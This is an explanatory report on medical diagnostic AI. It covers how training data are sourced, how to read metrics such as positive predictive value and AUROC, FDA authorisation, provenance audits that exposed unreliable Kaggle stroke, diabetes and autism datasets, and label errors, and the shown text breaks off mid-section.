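# Diagnostic AI trained on scraped or synthetic medical data: checking its reliability and meeting regulators' demands for evidence

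## How diagnostic AI is built, tested and authorised

Diagnostic AI is software that uses a patient's images, records or test results to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates such software when it counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence in Software as a Medical Device* gives as examples an imaging system that helps diagnose skin cancer and a sensor that estimates the probability of a heart attack.

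Most current diagnostic AI relies on machine learning. Developers supply examples labelled with diagnoses rather than writing rules for recognising the disease, and a training program adjusts the software until its answers mostly match the labels. The software's reliability therefore depends heavily on which patients the examples came from, whether the diagnoses were right, and whether each record describes a real patient.

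Regulators from several countries work together in the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF). IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft that is neither regulation nor guidance, divides the life of an AI device into eight steps, from planning to withdrawal from use. A model for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays can illustrate the steps that lead up to a product.

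### Where the images come from

A developer building a model to diagnose pneumonia needs thousands of chest X-rays from patients with and without the disease. The developer can draw on four kinds of data.

When data are collected for the purpose, a study protocol fixes in advance which patients take part, which equipment takes the images and who decides on the diagnosis. Research cohorts such as the Human Phenotype Project come close to this. *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?* (Peng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) used the project's ultrasound images of neck arteries, from people aged 40 to 75, to train a model.

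Routine hospital data are a by-product of care. For example, CheXpert is a large public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford's hospital. Doctors ordered each X-ray for a reason, so the collection has a higher proportion of sick people than the general population, and radiologists described the images for other doctors.

Scraped data are images, text or records that a developer copies from websites, publications or public repositories, and that were not collected for the developer's purpose. Examples include figures from journal articles and the tables of stroke and diabetes records on Kaggle, a site where users share data sets. Scraped data often lack provenance, which is a record of who collected the data, from whom, when, where, how and why.

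Synthetic data are records or images that a statistical or generative model produces. Peng and colleagues generated chest X-rays of people who do not exist by typing descriptions of patients and diseases into Nano Banana, a general-purpose image generator.

These kinds of data overlap in practice. A developer who downloads CheXpert from its publisher gets hospital data with a description attached. If someone re-posts some of the images elsewhere without the description, the next developer to find them has scraped data. Generators are trained on broad collections of images and text, and Peng and colleagues warn that their output may resemble public medical data sets that were in the training material.

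Cost is one reason developers turn to scraped and synthetic data. A radiologist who spends one minute on each X-ray needs almost 1,700 hours, roughly a working year, to read 100,000 of them, and a careful developer wants more than one reader per image. Privacy is another reason, because hospitals hold their images separately and under legal restrictions. Scraped images are already public and synthetic ones show no real person, although using either may still be unlawful. Developers also need examples of rare diseases. A hospital that takes 100,000 X-rays a year will see a condition that affects one X-ray in 10,000 about ten times a year. An image generator can produce thousands of supposed examples in far less time, but they may not look like the real disease.

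### Labels, training and the held-out test

Each X-ray needs a label, here "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The reference standard is the method used to decide what a patient really has. It might be one radiologist's opinion, the majority view of a panel, or a combination of the image with laboratory results and the later course of the illness. Many developers of large data sets use a program to extract the labels from written radiology reports, which is cheap but adds further label errors, meaning cases with the wrong diagnosis attached.

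The developer then splits the patients into groups. Of 10,000 patients, 7,000 might be used for training, 1,000 for tuning and 2,000 for testing. All of a patient's images have to go into the same group. Two X-rays of the same person look alike, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, the model can score well by recognising the person. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from test cases reaches the model during development and inflates its score.

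A computer stores an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. The model is usually a neural network, in effect a very long formula with millions of adjustable numbers, and it turns the grid into a score between 0 and 1. The training program compares the score with the label, calculates how each number contributed to the error, and shifts each one slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times over all the training images.

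Developers rarely train a diagnostic model from scratch. Peng and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs from the web, and trained them further on medical images. So even a model trained on impeccable X-rays may have learned partly from data that its developer never saw.

If training goes on too long, the model begins to memorise its examples. To catch this, the developer tracks the model's error on the tuning group, stops training when that error no longer falls, and picks the version that does best. That version's tuning result overstates its performance, because the developer chose it using those same patients. The developer therefore holds out a separate test group until every decision is final, and uses it only once.

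Engineers often call the data used to tune a model the "validation set", but medical device regulators use "validation" to mean showing that a finished product does what it is intended to do. A developer who reports "validation accuracy" may therefore mean accuracy on the tuning data, which tends to be higher than accuracy on new data.

If all 10,000 patients came from one hospital, the held-out test patients and the training patients share that hospital's X-ray machines, referral habits and mix of diseases, which can make the model look more accurate than it would be elsewhere. External validation addresses this by testing the finished model on patients from sites or periods that were not used in its development.

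### How to read the scores

The pneumonia model produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the software flags a patient. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the software clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but reduces specificity.

To judge how far to trust a positive result, a doctor needs the test's positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct. This can't be worked out from sensitivity and specificity alone, because it also depends on prevalence, the share of tested people who have the disease. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1% of them are ill.

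| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test positive | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| Test negative | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Of the 10 people who are ill, the test finds 9. Of the 990 who are healthy, it wrongly flags 10%, which is 99. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are right, or about 8%. As a formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

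With the numbers above this gives 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083, so about 8% of positive results are right. If the same unchanged software tests a group in which 20% are ill, such as people who come to an emergency department with fever and a cough, it produces 180 true and 80 false positives per 1,000 patients, and 69% of the positive results are right.

The table also shows why accuracy, the share of all results that are right, is a poor guide. The test is right for 900 of the 1,000 people. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be right for 990 but would miss all 10 people who were ill.

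The same arithmetic applies to products on the market. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes the FDA's device summaries, lists software for detecting pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that has a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 92.2%. If one X-ray in 100 showed a pneumothorax, about 11% of the software's alarms would be correct. That may be acceptable for this product, which moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue and leaves the diagnosis to the radiologist, but an alarm alone would be a poor basis for inserting a chest drain.

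The same software has an AUROC of 0.979. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, sometimes shortened to AUC) is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The calculation uses neither a threshold nor the disease's prevalence, which makes AUROC convenient for comparing models but also means that a model with a high AUROC can still produce a great many false alarms.

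An AUROC measures how well a model performs on a particular set of patients. When Peng and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on real X-rays from CheXpert, it reached 0.845 on one outside data set and 0.908 on another.

AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. If someone halved every score, the AUROC would stay the same, but a patient with a 40% risk of pneumonia would appear to have a 20% risk. Calibration measures how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk should have the disease. Peng and colleagues compared classifiers trained on generated images with classifiers trained on real ones. For pneumonia and kidney stones, the AUROCs did not differ significantly, but the calibration curves did, and the classifiers trained on generated images were better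 calibrated. In other tasks, training on generated images alone tended to produce overestimates of risk.

### From a model to a medical device

A model with good scores still has to be built into a product. IMDRF distinguishes the model, a mathematical construct that turns new input into a prediction, from the device, which has a medical purpose and contains one or more models. The device version of the pneumonia model also has to receive images from the hospital's systems and display its result in a form that a tired doctor will read correctly.

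It also needs an intended use, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the device is for, which patients it is for and who should use it. This statement can be narrow, as it is for ChestView US, a product close to the example. According to the text that Innolitics reproduces, the software analyses chest X-rays of patients who have symptoms such as cough or breathlessness, or in whom a doctor suspects certain findings. It draws boxes around four kinds of abnormality. One is consolidation, a dense patch in the lung that pneumonia often causes, but pneumonia itself is not one of the four. Radiologists and emergency physicians are meant to use the software as an aid while they read the image.

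An aid of this kind has to be judged by how well doctors perform with it, not only by the software's own score. Makers therefore run reader studies, in which doctors interpret X-rays with and without the software. The maker of qXR-Detect, which highlights suspicious regions on chest X-rays, trained its algorithm on about 2.5 million X-rays from the United States, the European Union, India, Vietnam and Brazil. In its reader study, according to Innolitics's summary, 18 doctors read 301 cases, and their AUROC rose from 0.847 without the software to 0.872 with it. The gain is real but small, and no one would have predicted it from the number of training images.

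Software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, whether it runs inside a scanner or on an ordinary computer. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), Congress has excluded software for hospital administration, for a healthy lifestyle unconnected with disease, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data. Congress also excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals, provided that they can check the basis for those recommendations themselves. That last exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so the pneumonia model is a device.

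A device regulator decides whether a manufacturer may sell a device for a particular intended use. The evidence it requires depends on the device's risk. FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, and most AI devices so far fall into the middle one, for moderate risk. Their makers usually have to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, though there are other routes to authorisation. In its letter of 16 January 2026 on qXR-Detect, which Innolitics reproduces, FDA found the device equivalent "for the indications for use stated". That finding does not extend to other patients or purposes, or to the model in general.

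### How many devices FDA has authorised

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices begins in 1995. The update of 4 September 2026 has 1,614 entries, the latest decided on 29 June, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). Mesko (2026) gives the same total in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these devices, 1,230 (76%) are for radiology, and Mesko found none that uses generative AI. A Taiwanese news report from December, 康 (2026), *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, also gives a total above 1,600.

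*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) gives a lower figure, 1,357, because it counts only to 5 December 2025. New authorisations account for most of the difference. Part of the rest is probably due to the FDA's habit of adding older decisions late. MedTech Dive counted 331 authorisations for 2025 in the March 2026 update, and the September version has 335.

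Even the newest total is incomplete. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that carries the list, says staff find the devices mainly by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications, so a device whose documents lack such terms can be left off. According to the same page, the summaries omit most of what an application may contain. A hospital that looks up a product there may learn which countries the training images came from, as with qXR-Detect, but may not learn whether any of them were scraped or synthetic.

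A place on the list also does not mean that patients fare better with the device. Lunde searched trial registries and the medical literature for all 1,357 devices and could link 34 to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows what happens to them. For three devices, researchers had measured outcomes such as deaths, illness or hospital readmissions.

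## Tracing where the training data came from

A developer can download a table of patient records and train a model on it without learning whether the patients existed. The model will fit whatever patterns the table contains, and testing it on held-out records from the same table will confirm them, so someone has to check separately where the data came from. In a provenance audit, the auditor looks for the original source, establishes who collected the data, when, where, how and why, checks consent and licence, and then tests whether the records look real. At least 125 published studies are based on data that would fail such an audit.

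### Two data sets behind 125 studies

Gibson, White and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, examined two popular Kaggle data sets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Each is a table with one row per supposed patient. The stroke table has 5,110 rows, with columns including age, body mass index, blood glucose and whether the person had a stroke. Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student in Australia, had been looking for data for his own prediction models and could not find out where the two sets had come from.

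The team checked both tables against nine items from the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024), a checklist of 27 items that researchers should report when they develop or test a prediction model. The items on data include the type of source (such as a trial, a registry or routine care), the dates of collection, the clinics involved and the rules for including patients. Both tables scored 0 out of 9, according to Gibson's employer, the Queensland University of Technology (QUT, 2026).

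A score of 0 doesn't prove that data are fake, because a genuine table uploaded without a description would get the same score. But Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reported in May 2026 that the team also found thousands of duplicated patients and very few missing values. Real patient records rarely look like that. Gibson and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify that either table was authentic and that neither should inform research or practice. It is still unknown who made the tables or how.

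The team searched for studies that had used the datasets. Their February 2026 preprint counted 124, and the article published in June counted 125. The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets* adds that the models came from 32 countries, and that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Another 86 review articles cited the models. Barnett, a statistician on the team, described this to Retraction Watch as a kind of laundering, since few readers of a review check the data behind each study in it.

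Some of the models have moved beyond research papers. Gibson and colleagues found evidence of clinical use for three and a medical device patent that cited one. Eleven more had become tools with a user interface, and two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still publicly accessible. The evidence of clinical use is thin, however. Retraction Watch's examples are an article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use the model, one that reported a successful stroke diagnosis, and one that said its developers were deploying the model in a local heart clinic. These are the developers' own statements, and they don't indicate how many patients were involved.

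As of December 2026, there is no documented case of any of these models harming a patient. This is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor misled by an online risk calculator may never find out, and no one appears to have followed up the patients.

Journals had retracted seven of the articles by 10 July 2026. In the *Retraction Note* (2026) for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues, the editors of *Scientific Reports* wrote that concerns had arisen about the stroke table, that the researchers could not supply further information about its provenance or accuracy, and that the editors had therefore lost confidence in the results. The editors expected the people who had used the data to show where they came from, and did not themselves try to show that the data were false. All five researchers disagreed with the retraction. Both researchers in the *Retraction Note* (2026) for Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi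 also disagreed with theirs. In the *Retraction Note* (2026) for El-Geneedy, Moustafa and colleagues, two researchers agreed and three did not.

It isn't clear how common such data sets are. Gibson and colleagues picked two that were widely used and poorly documented, so their results can't be extended to Kaggle's other half a million or so data sets. Medical Brief points out that the platform has plenty of reliable ones. Barnett's team plans to audit 100 Kaggle data sets to find out.

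### Finding the original source

The auditor starts with the training file and traces it back, step by step, to the people who collected the data. The auditor then checks whether the file has the same number of records, the same columns and, most importantly, the same labels as the original release.

Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) describes more than a dozen papers published since 2023 that report high accuracy for AI models predicting blood type from fingerprints. The developers trained the models on several image collections from Kaggle. Researchers in Australia say the images appear to come from a single older collection, the Sokoto Coventry Fingerprint Dataset, which has no information on blood type. If they are right, someone added the blood types afterwards, and tracing the images to their source would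 have been enough to reveal this. High accuracy does not rule out invented labels, because a model can score well on them if, for example, several versions of one fingerprint share a label and end up in both the training and the test group.

Copies like these are common on sharing platforms and often come with less information than the original. *Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) examined how 30 heavily cited data sets, ten each of medical images, ordinary images and text, appeared on Kaggle and on Hugging Face, a similar platform. It found duplicates, vague licences, a lack of permanent identifiers and missing metadata (the information that accompanies an image, such as the patient's number, age and sex).

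A dataset can lose patient and scanner details when someone re-uploads it. For example, a hospital might release chest X-rays with a patient number, age, sex and scanner for each one. A user who wants to train a classifier needs only the images and diagnoses, so may upload only those to the platform, perhaps in two folders named "pneumonia" and "normal". Without the patient numbers, the next developer can't make sure that all of one patient's X-rays go into the same group, whether training or test. The developer also can't check whether most of the sick patients came from one hospital and most of the healthy ones from another, in which case the model might learn to recognise the hospital's scanner instead of the disease.

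Corrections to a dataset also fail to reach copies of it. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues note that the website for LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of lung scans, marks errors and updated labels in red type. A developer who downloaded the scans from somewhere else has no reason to check that website.

Researchers have continued to run into these problems since *Copycats* appeared. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* (2026) acknowledges that its fracture detector may have been trained and tested on some of the same patients, which couldn't be ruled out because the public X-rays came without patient identifiers. The developers had removed duplicate files, but that wouldn't catch two different X-rays of the same wrist.

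Even an original release can have scattered documentation. *HISTAI*, a commentary on a large collection of pathology slides of the same name, describes a table that gives the final diagnosis in the "Conclusion" column. The "Diagnosis" column probably holds what the referring doctor suspected before the pathologist looked. Only the Hugging Face page explains which column to use, and the accompanying paper and official website don't mention it. A developer who read only the paper could easily have trained a model on the referring doctors' guesses.

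*Towards equitable AI for women’s health*, a catalogue of data for AI research, excludes any source of unknown provenance. Where its compilers found several versions of a data set, they listed the most transparent one. For a well-known set of heart disease records, for example, they chose the version in the University of California, Irvine's repository over the copy on Kaggle. Other developers could adopt the same rule.

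Papers that use a data set are a poor guide to its origin. Various articles attributed the stroke table to clinics in Bangladesh, to clinical volunteers, to "prestigious healthcare organizations" and to electronic health records from the consultancy McKinsey & Company. Barnett told Retraction Watch that most of these researchers were "clearly lying". Some may only have repeated a guess they had read elsewhere, but the accounts can't all be true. The auditor needs a statement from whoever collected the data, and if the published documents don't contain one, the simplest course is to write and ask for it.

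### Who, when, where, how and why

Once the auditor has found the source, its documentation should answer five questions.

| Question | What the auditor looks for | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Who? | The institution that collected the data, and the rules for including patients | Someone can confirm that the patients existed |
| When? | The first and last dates of collection | Scanners, treatments and definitions of disease change |
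| Where? | The country, the clinics and the equipment | The developer can compare these patients with those in the intended use |
| How? | The method of measurement, and who decided on the diagnosis | The labels are only as good as the reference standard |
| Why? | Care, research, teaching or something else | Teaching collections favour striking cases, and hospital collections favour sick people |

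Many genuine data sets come with answers to only some of these questions. According to the documentation of the fracture X-rays, for instance, a consultant surgeon verified the labels, but there is too little detail to tell how. The auditor should record such gaps as unknown rather than guess. How much a gap matters depends on the use. A developer can probably use some training images without knowing their exact dates, but the data can't support a medical claim if nobody can say who the patients were or who diagnosed them.

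Some databases do much of this work before releasing any data. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) contrasts sharing platforms with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, where full-time staff validate all new data. Elizabeth Green, a data integrity researcher whom Dominy interviewed, praises DermAtlas, an open collection of skin images, as very helpful in diagnosing some extremely rare conditions, so openness itself isn't the problem.

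### Consent and licence

In 2019 a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, downloaded photographs of children from websites about autism, added photographs of other children, and uploaded the result to Kaggle. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks*, the dataset has more than 2,900 faces, half of them labeled "autistic", and researchers around the world used it to train neural networks that were supposed to detect autism from a child's face.

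When another Kaggle user asked about consent, Piosenka replied that all the images were publicly available and that nothing could be more ethical than promoting early detection. But Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, told The Transmitter that a family that puts a child's picture online has not thereby agreed to its use in research. A licence on the download page doesn't solve the problem, because an uploader can't grant rights that belong to someone else. The auditor has to find the original owner's licence and check that it covers commercial products, which many research licences don't.

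Scraping also made the diagnoses impossible to check. Clinicians diagnose autism by assessing behaviour, and the psychologist Dorothy Bishop pointed out that nobody could find out whether a clinician had ever assessed the children in the photographs, because nobody knew who they were. The two halves of the set also came from different places. Tim Kersjes, head of research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, said in *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* (Becker's Behavioral Health) that the comparison photographs came from across the internet. A network could therefore have scored well by picking up differences in cropping or picture quality between autism websites and other websites.

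Bishop and Alvares both say that facial features can't be used to diagnose autism. Alvares still considers the link between the two a legitimate research question, because the face and brain develop at around the same time before birth. She says researchers would need a large set of standardised photographs, taken with consent, of children with and without a clinically confirmed diagnosis to study it.

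Kaggle had removed Piosenka's dataset by May 2022 for breaking the site's terms of service. He put the files on Google Drive and posted the link on Kaggle, where two other users had uploaded what seem to be copies. Those copies disappeared only after The Transmitter contacted Google, which owns Kaggle, in late 2025. By then at least 90 publications had cited some version of the dataset, 25 of them in journals of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers.

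Springer Nature searched its publications, found 38 that had used the photographs and began to retract them in November 2025. Becker's Behavioral Health reported in March 2026 that the publisher had retracted all 38. Springer Nature planned to remove the text of all but one, leaving only the title, author names and retraction note. Other publishers have been slower. In August 2026 Wiley and the Institution of Engineering and Technology retracted *Autism Spectrum Disorder Detection Using Facial Images* (Ahmad, Rashid and colleagues, 2024), citing the lack of independent verification of the diagnoses and of consent from the children or their parents. The researchers disagreed with this decision too.

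### Testing whether the records look real

Examining the records themselves should come last in the audit because it can expose bad data but can't confirm that the data is good. A competent generator can produce synthetic records with realistic averages, realistic gaps and no duplicates.

An auditor can begin by calculating how many duplicate rows to expect by chance. Suppose a table of 5,000 patients gives age in years, sex, blood glucose to two decimal places and body mass index to one. With about 80 possible ages, 2 sexes, 15,000 glucose values and 300 body mass index values, there are 80 × 2 × 15,000 × 300 = 720 million combinations. The table has 5,000 × 4,999 ÷ 2, or about 12.5 million, pairs of patients. If every combination were equally likely, the expected number of identical pairs would be 12.5 ÷ 720, or roughly 0.02. Real values cluster around the average, which makes chance matches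 more common, but even at 50 times that rate the expected number would be below one. Hundreds of identical rows therefore need an explanation. Someone may have copied rows to enlarge the file, or the table may list repeat visits.

The calculation depends on how detailed the columns are. If the table gave only age, sex and whether the patient had high blood pressure, there would be only 320 possible combinations for 5,000 patients, so duplicates would be unavoidable and would not be evidence of where the data came from.

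Reviewers can check missing values in a similar way. In ordinary care, patients skip tests and staff forget to write things down. If a table has ten measurements and each is missing for 5% of patients, independently of the others, about 60% of patients (0.95^10) will have a complete row. Gaps tend to cluster in the same patients, so the true share is usually somewhat higher. If nearly every row is complete, someone has probably removed patients with missing values, filled in the gaps or invented the rows. The first two are normal practice, but the documentation should mention them.

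Impossible combinations are easier to find. The auditor can look for patients who left hospital before they arrived, three-year-olds recorded as smokers, or a body mass index that doesn't match the height and weight in the same row. A person who weighs 80 kilograms and is 1.60 metres tall has an index of 80 ÷ 1.60², or about 31. A few mismatches suggest typing errors, but if they are common, either the columns were filled independently or rows have been scrambled.

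For photographs, the auditor can use a reverse image search to find other places on the web where a picture appears. A program can find copies within a collection by shrinking each image to a tiny grid, recording a one or a zero for whether each square is brighter than its neighbour, and comparing the resulting strings. Two copies of a photograph produce nearly the same string even if someone has resized one of them. Different chest X-rays can also produce similar strings because they all look rather alike, so a person has to check the matches.

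Simple checks like these exposed problems in a Kaggle dataset of supposed stroke patients. Its "droopy" folder, named after the drooping face that is a common sign of stroke, held 1,024 images of "different patients", according to the dataset's creator. Barnett scrolled through it and recognised Sylvester Stallone as Rambo, George Clooney, Angelina Jolie and Daniel Craig. For several of them, the same picture appeared more than once. Using a reverse image search, he and Gibson found that many of the other photographs showed Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that also makes one side of the face droop.

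The Bell's palsy photographs are a more dangerous mistake than the celebrity ones. A doctor who sees a drooping face has to distinguish a stroke, which is an emergency, from Bell's palsy, which usually gets better. A model that has learned to call Bell's palsy a stroke would fail at the distinction doctors most need help with. A paper published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2025 used the photographs to train a model for detecting strokes in real time. After Retraction Watch asked about it, the journal added a warning, and it retracted the paper on 29 June 2026.

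Getting the photographs off Kaggle was harder. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, Barnett first told the company that the set was scientific nonsense, but Kaggle didn't remove it. He then matched four of the photographs to an old article in the *Journal of the Canadian Dental Association*. Several of these seem to show a girl who had consented to their use in the article but not to a public download. The journal complained of copyright infringement, and by July Kaggle had taken the set down. The page now shows only an error message, so developers who already have the files can't learn there why the set was removed. At least two more papers that used the photographs came out in 2026.

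### "Others have used it"

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the stroke and diabetes tables did not break its rules. A spokesperson said that the use of synthetic data on the platform is "entirely legitimate", but that such datasets are for benchmarking and development, not for medical research or decisions about patients. Kaggle relies on users to describe where their data come from.

The principle is reasonable, and some researchers observe it. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* (2026) used 1,000 public records whose documentation didn't show whether they were real, partly synthetic or wholly synthetic. The researchers disclosed this and used the records only to compare methods. But users can follow Kaggle's principle only if the page makes clear that the data are synthetic, and nobody has established whether the two tables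 are synthetic. A table like this also has limited value as a benchmark. If someone generated the rows with a simple formula, the method that best recovers the formula will win, but it may not be the best one for patients.

Naeem Ramzan, a co-author of the retracted paper by Hassan and colleagues, offered a different defence. When Gibson and Barnett criticised the paper on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research, Ramzan cited 25 other articles that had used the same table and called the table a "commonly accepted resource for experimental evaluation". In July 2026 another preprint described the table as "widely adopted" and said it had appeared in more than 100 articles. That figure came from the work in which Barnett and his colleagues had warned against using the table.

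A shared data set makes it easier to compare methods, which partly justifies using it in a paper that claims only that one algorithm fits the table better than another. It doesn't justify claims about patients. Studies that use the same file aren't independent, and if its rows are invented, the 125th study is no more reliable than the first. Most of the articles nevertheless made recommendations for practice.

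Several people have proposed ways to make such defences unnecessary. Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to require information on where data came from. Ben Van Calster, a biostatistician who helped to develop the reporting guidelines, accepts that repositories can't control how people use data but thinks they should document the data better. Felix Ritchie, an economist whom Dominy interviewed, would like a register of validated data sets, and Dominy suggests protecting it with blockchain technology. That would show whether anyone had altered a file since its registration, but whoever validates the data beforehand would still have to check that the patients existed.

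### Image collections from papers, social media and teaching videos

The stroke and autism sets are small enough for one person to look through, but the collections that developers use to train large medical models on images together with text are far too big. PMC-15M, which Microsoft researchers assembled, has about 15 million pairs of images and captions. At one minute per pair, one person would take 250,000 hours, or nearly 150 working years, to check them all.

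A program builds a collection like this by downloading openly available research articles, cutting out the figures and pairing each with its caption. Many figures have several panels, so either the program has to split them and match each panel to its part of the caption, or the model has to learn from the unsplit figure and its full caption. OpenPath, which a team at Stanford University released in 2023, has more than 200,000 pathology images, mostly from Twitter, where pathologists post interesting cases under agreed hashtags. The text comes from the posts and their replies. For Quilt-1M, also from 2023, researchers at the University of Washington used teaching videos on YouTube. Their software transcribed the narration, found the moments when a slide was on screen, and matched those images with what the speaker was saying.

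Experts often wrote the text in such collections, so it is better than a folder name on Kaggle, but it leaves most of the five questions unanswered. A caption rarely gives the patient's age or the type of scanner, and a social media post may give a first impression that the laboratory later contradicted. People publish and teach unusual cases, so common diseases with an ordinary appearance are likely to be scarce. The same image can also appear in an article, a post and a lecture, with no record linking the copies.

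An auditor can still check a random sample. If 300 randomly chosen image-caption pairs have no faults, the share of faulty pairs in the whole collection is probably below 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which says that when *n* random cases have no faults, the upper limit on the fault rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. The check finds only faults that a person can see, such as a caption that belongs to another picture, so it won't reveal that a patient never gave consent.

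### What can be known about a foundation model

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large general model that another company has trained, often on data from the web. *Collaborative framework on responsible AI in LLM-driven CDSS for precision oncology*, which sets out principles for using language models in cancer care, recommends reporting the origin and type of all data sources, the number of individuals and duplicates, and the rules for including or excluding records. It also distinguishes the problems facing the company that trains the model from those facing the hospital that applies it. The hospital can describe only the patient records it added, so the description of the earlier training data has to come from the company.

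Some research groups name every data set they used, so an auditor can trace each one in the usual way. Other developers publish only a general description, such as "publicly available data". The auditor can't recover the missing details from the model itself, because it contains millions or billions of adjusted numbers but no list of sources. Some tests estimate whether a particular image or text was in the training data, mostly by checking whether the model performs unusually well on it, but the results are uncertain and the auditor must already have the right image or text to test. A company may be willing to give confidential details directly to the regulator, in what the FDA calls a master file.

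For the developer of a pneumonia model, this means recording the foundation model's exact version, licence, training cutoff date and whatever its maker has published about the training data, and asking the maker for the rest. The developer's own X-rays still have to pass the full audit. The choice of test data also matters more. If the foundation model may have learned from CheXpert, a good result on CheXpert doesn't show how the pneumonia model will do with new patients, even if the developer never trained on CheXpert. Unpublished hospital X-rays taken after the foundation model's training cutoff avoid this problem.

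## Checking that the labels are right

A developer may know where a set of X-rays came from without knowing what was wrong with the patients. The labels may come from a doctor, a program or a stranger on the web, and some are wrong. A model learns wrong answers from label errors in its training data, and errors in the test data distort its score, often by much more than their number would suggest.

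### Where labels come from

The most trusted labels come from a biopsy, in which a pathologist examines tissue under a microscope, or from follow-up, in which doctors see how the illness develops. But a biopsy needle can miss a tumour, and a disease found a year later may have started after the scan. Doctors also take tissue only from patients they already suspect are ill, so a developer who assumes that everyone else is healthy will label any missed cases as healthy.

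An expert panel is the next best source. Several doctors study the same image and settle on a diagnosis. This removes many of the mistakes that individual doctors make, but the panel can't detect a disease that the image doesn't show.

Having one radiologist label each case costs less than having several. In MURA, a Stanford collection of about 40,000 arm and hand X-rays, each examination is labelled "normal" or "abnormal" according to the radiologist who read it in routine care. Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, relabelled 714 randomly chosen cases. The original labels were correct for 92% of the fractures but only 60% of the cases of degenerative joint disease, perhaps because busy radiologists regard some wear as normal for the patient's age.

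For the largest collections, a program labels the X-rays by searching old radiology reports for the names of diseases and checking whether the radiologist is ruling them out, which it sometimes gets wrong. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia, although the X-ray is labelled "pneumonia". Different programs can also produce different labels. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compared two on MIMIC-CXR, a large collection from a Boston hospital, and gives a disagreement rate of 39.1% for an enlarged heart. Even a perfect program would miss some findings, because radiologists leave out those that the referring doctor already knows about, and some reports say only that nothing has changed.

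Labels taken from web captions and folder names are the hardest to check because there is usually no patient file to consult, as with the stroke photographs that turned out to show Bell's palsy. *CleanPatrick* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 skin photographs, takes its diagnoses from the captions of two online atlases. *PulmoX-Net* used 6,743 chest X-rays from Kaggle, with folder names as labels. Two clinicians reviewed 198 of the X-rays, about 3%, but the paper didn't present this as a check against clinical truth.

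### Random and systematic errors

A random error, such as a tired reader clicking the wrong box, can happen to any patient, while a systematic error affects the same kind of patient every time.

Random labelling errors matter less as the training set grows. Suppose a white patch appears on 80% of X-rays with pneumonia and 20% of those without, and a set with equal numbers of each has 10% of its labels swapped at random. The patch then appears on 74% of the X-rays labelled "pneumonia" (0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%) and 26% of the others. The errors have shrunk the gap from 60 percentage points to 48, but the patch is still more common on X-rays labelled "pneumonia". Chance typically moves the gap by about 9 points with 50 X-rays in each group, but by less than one point with 5,000, so a model trained on the larger set can learn what the patch means despite the errors.

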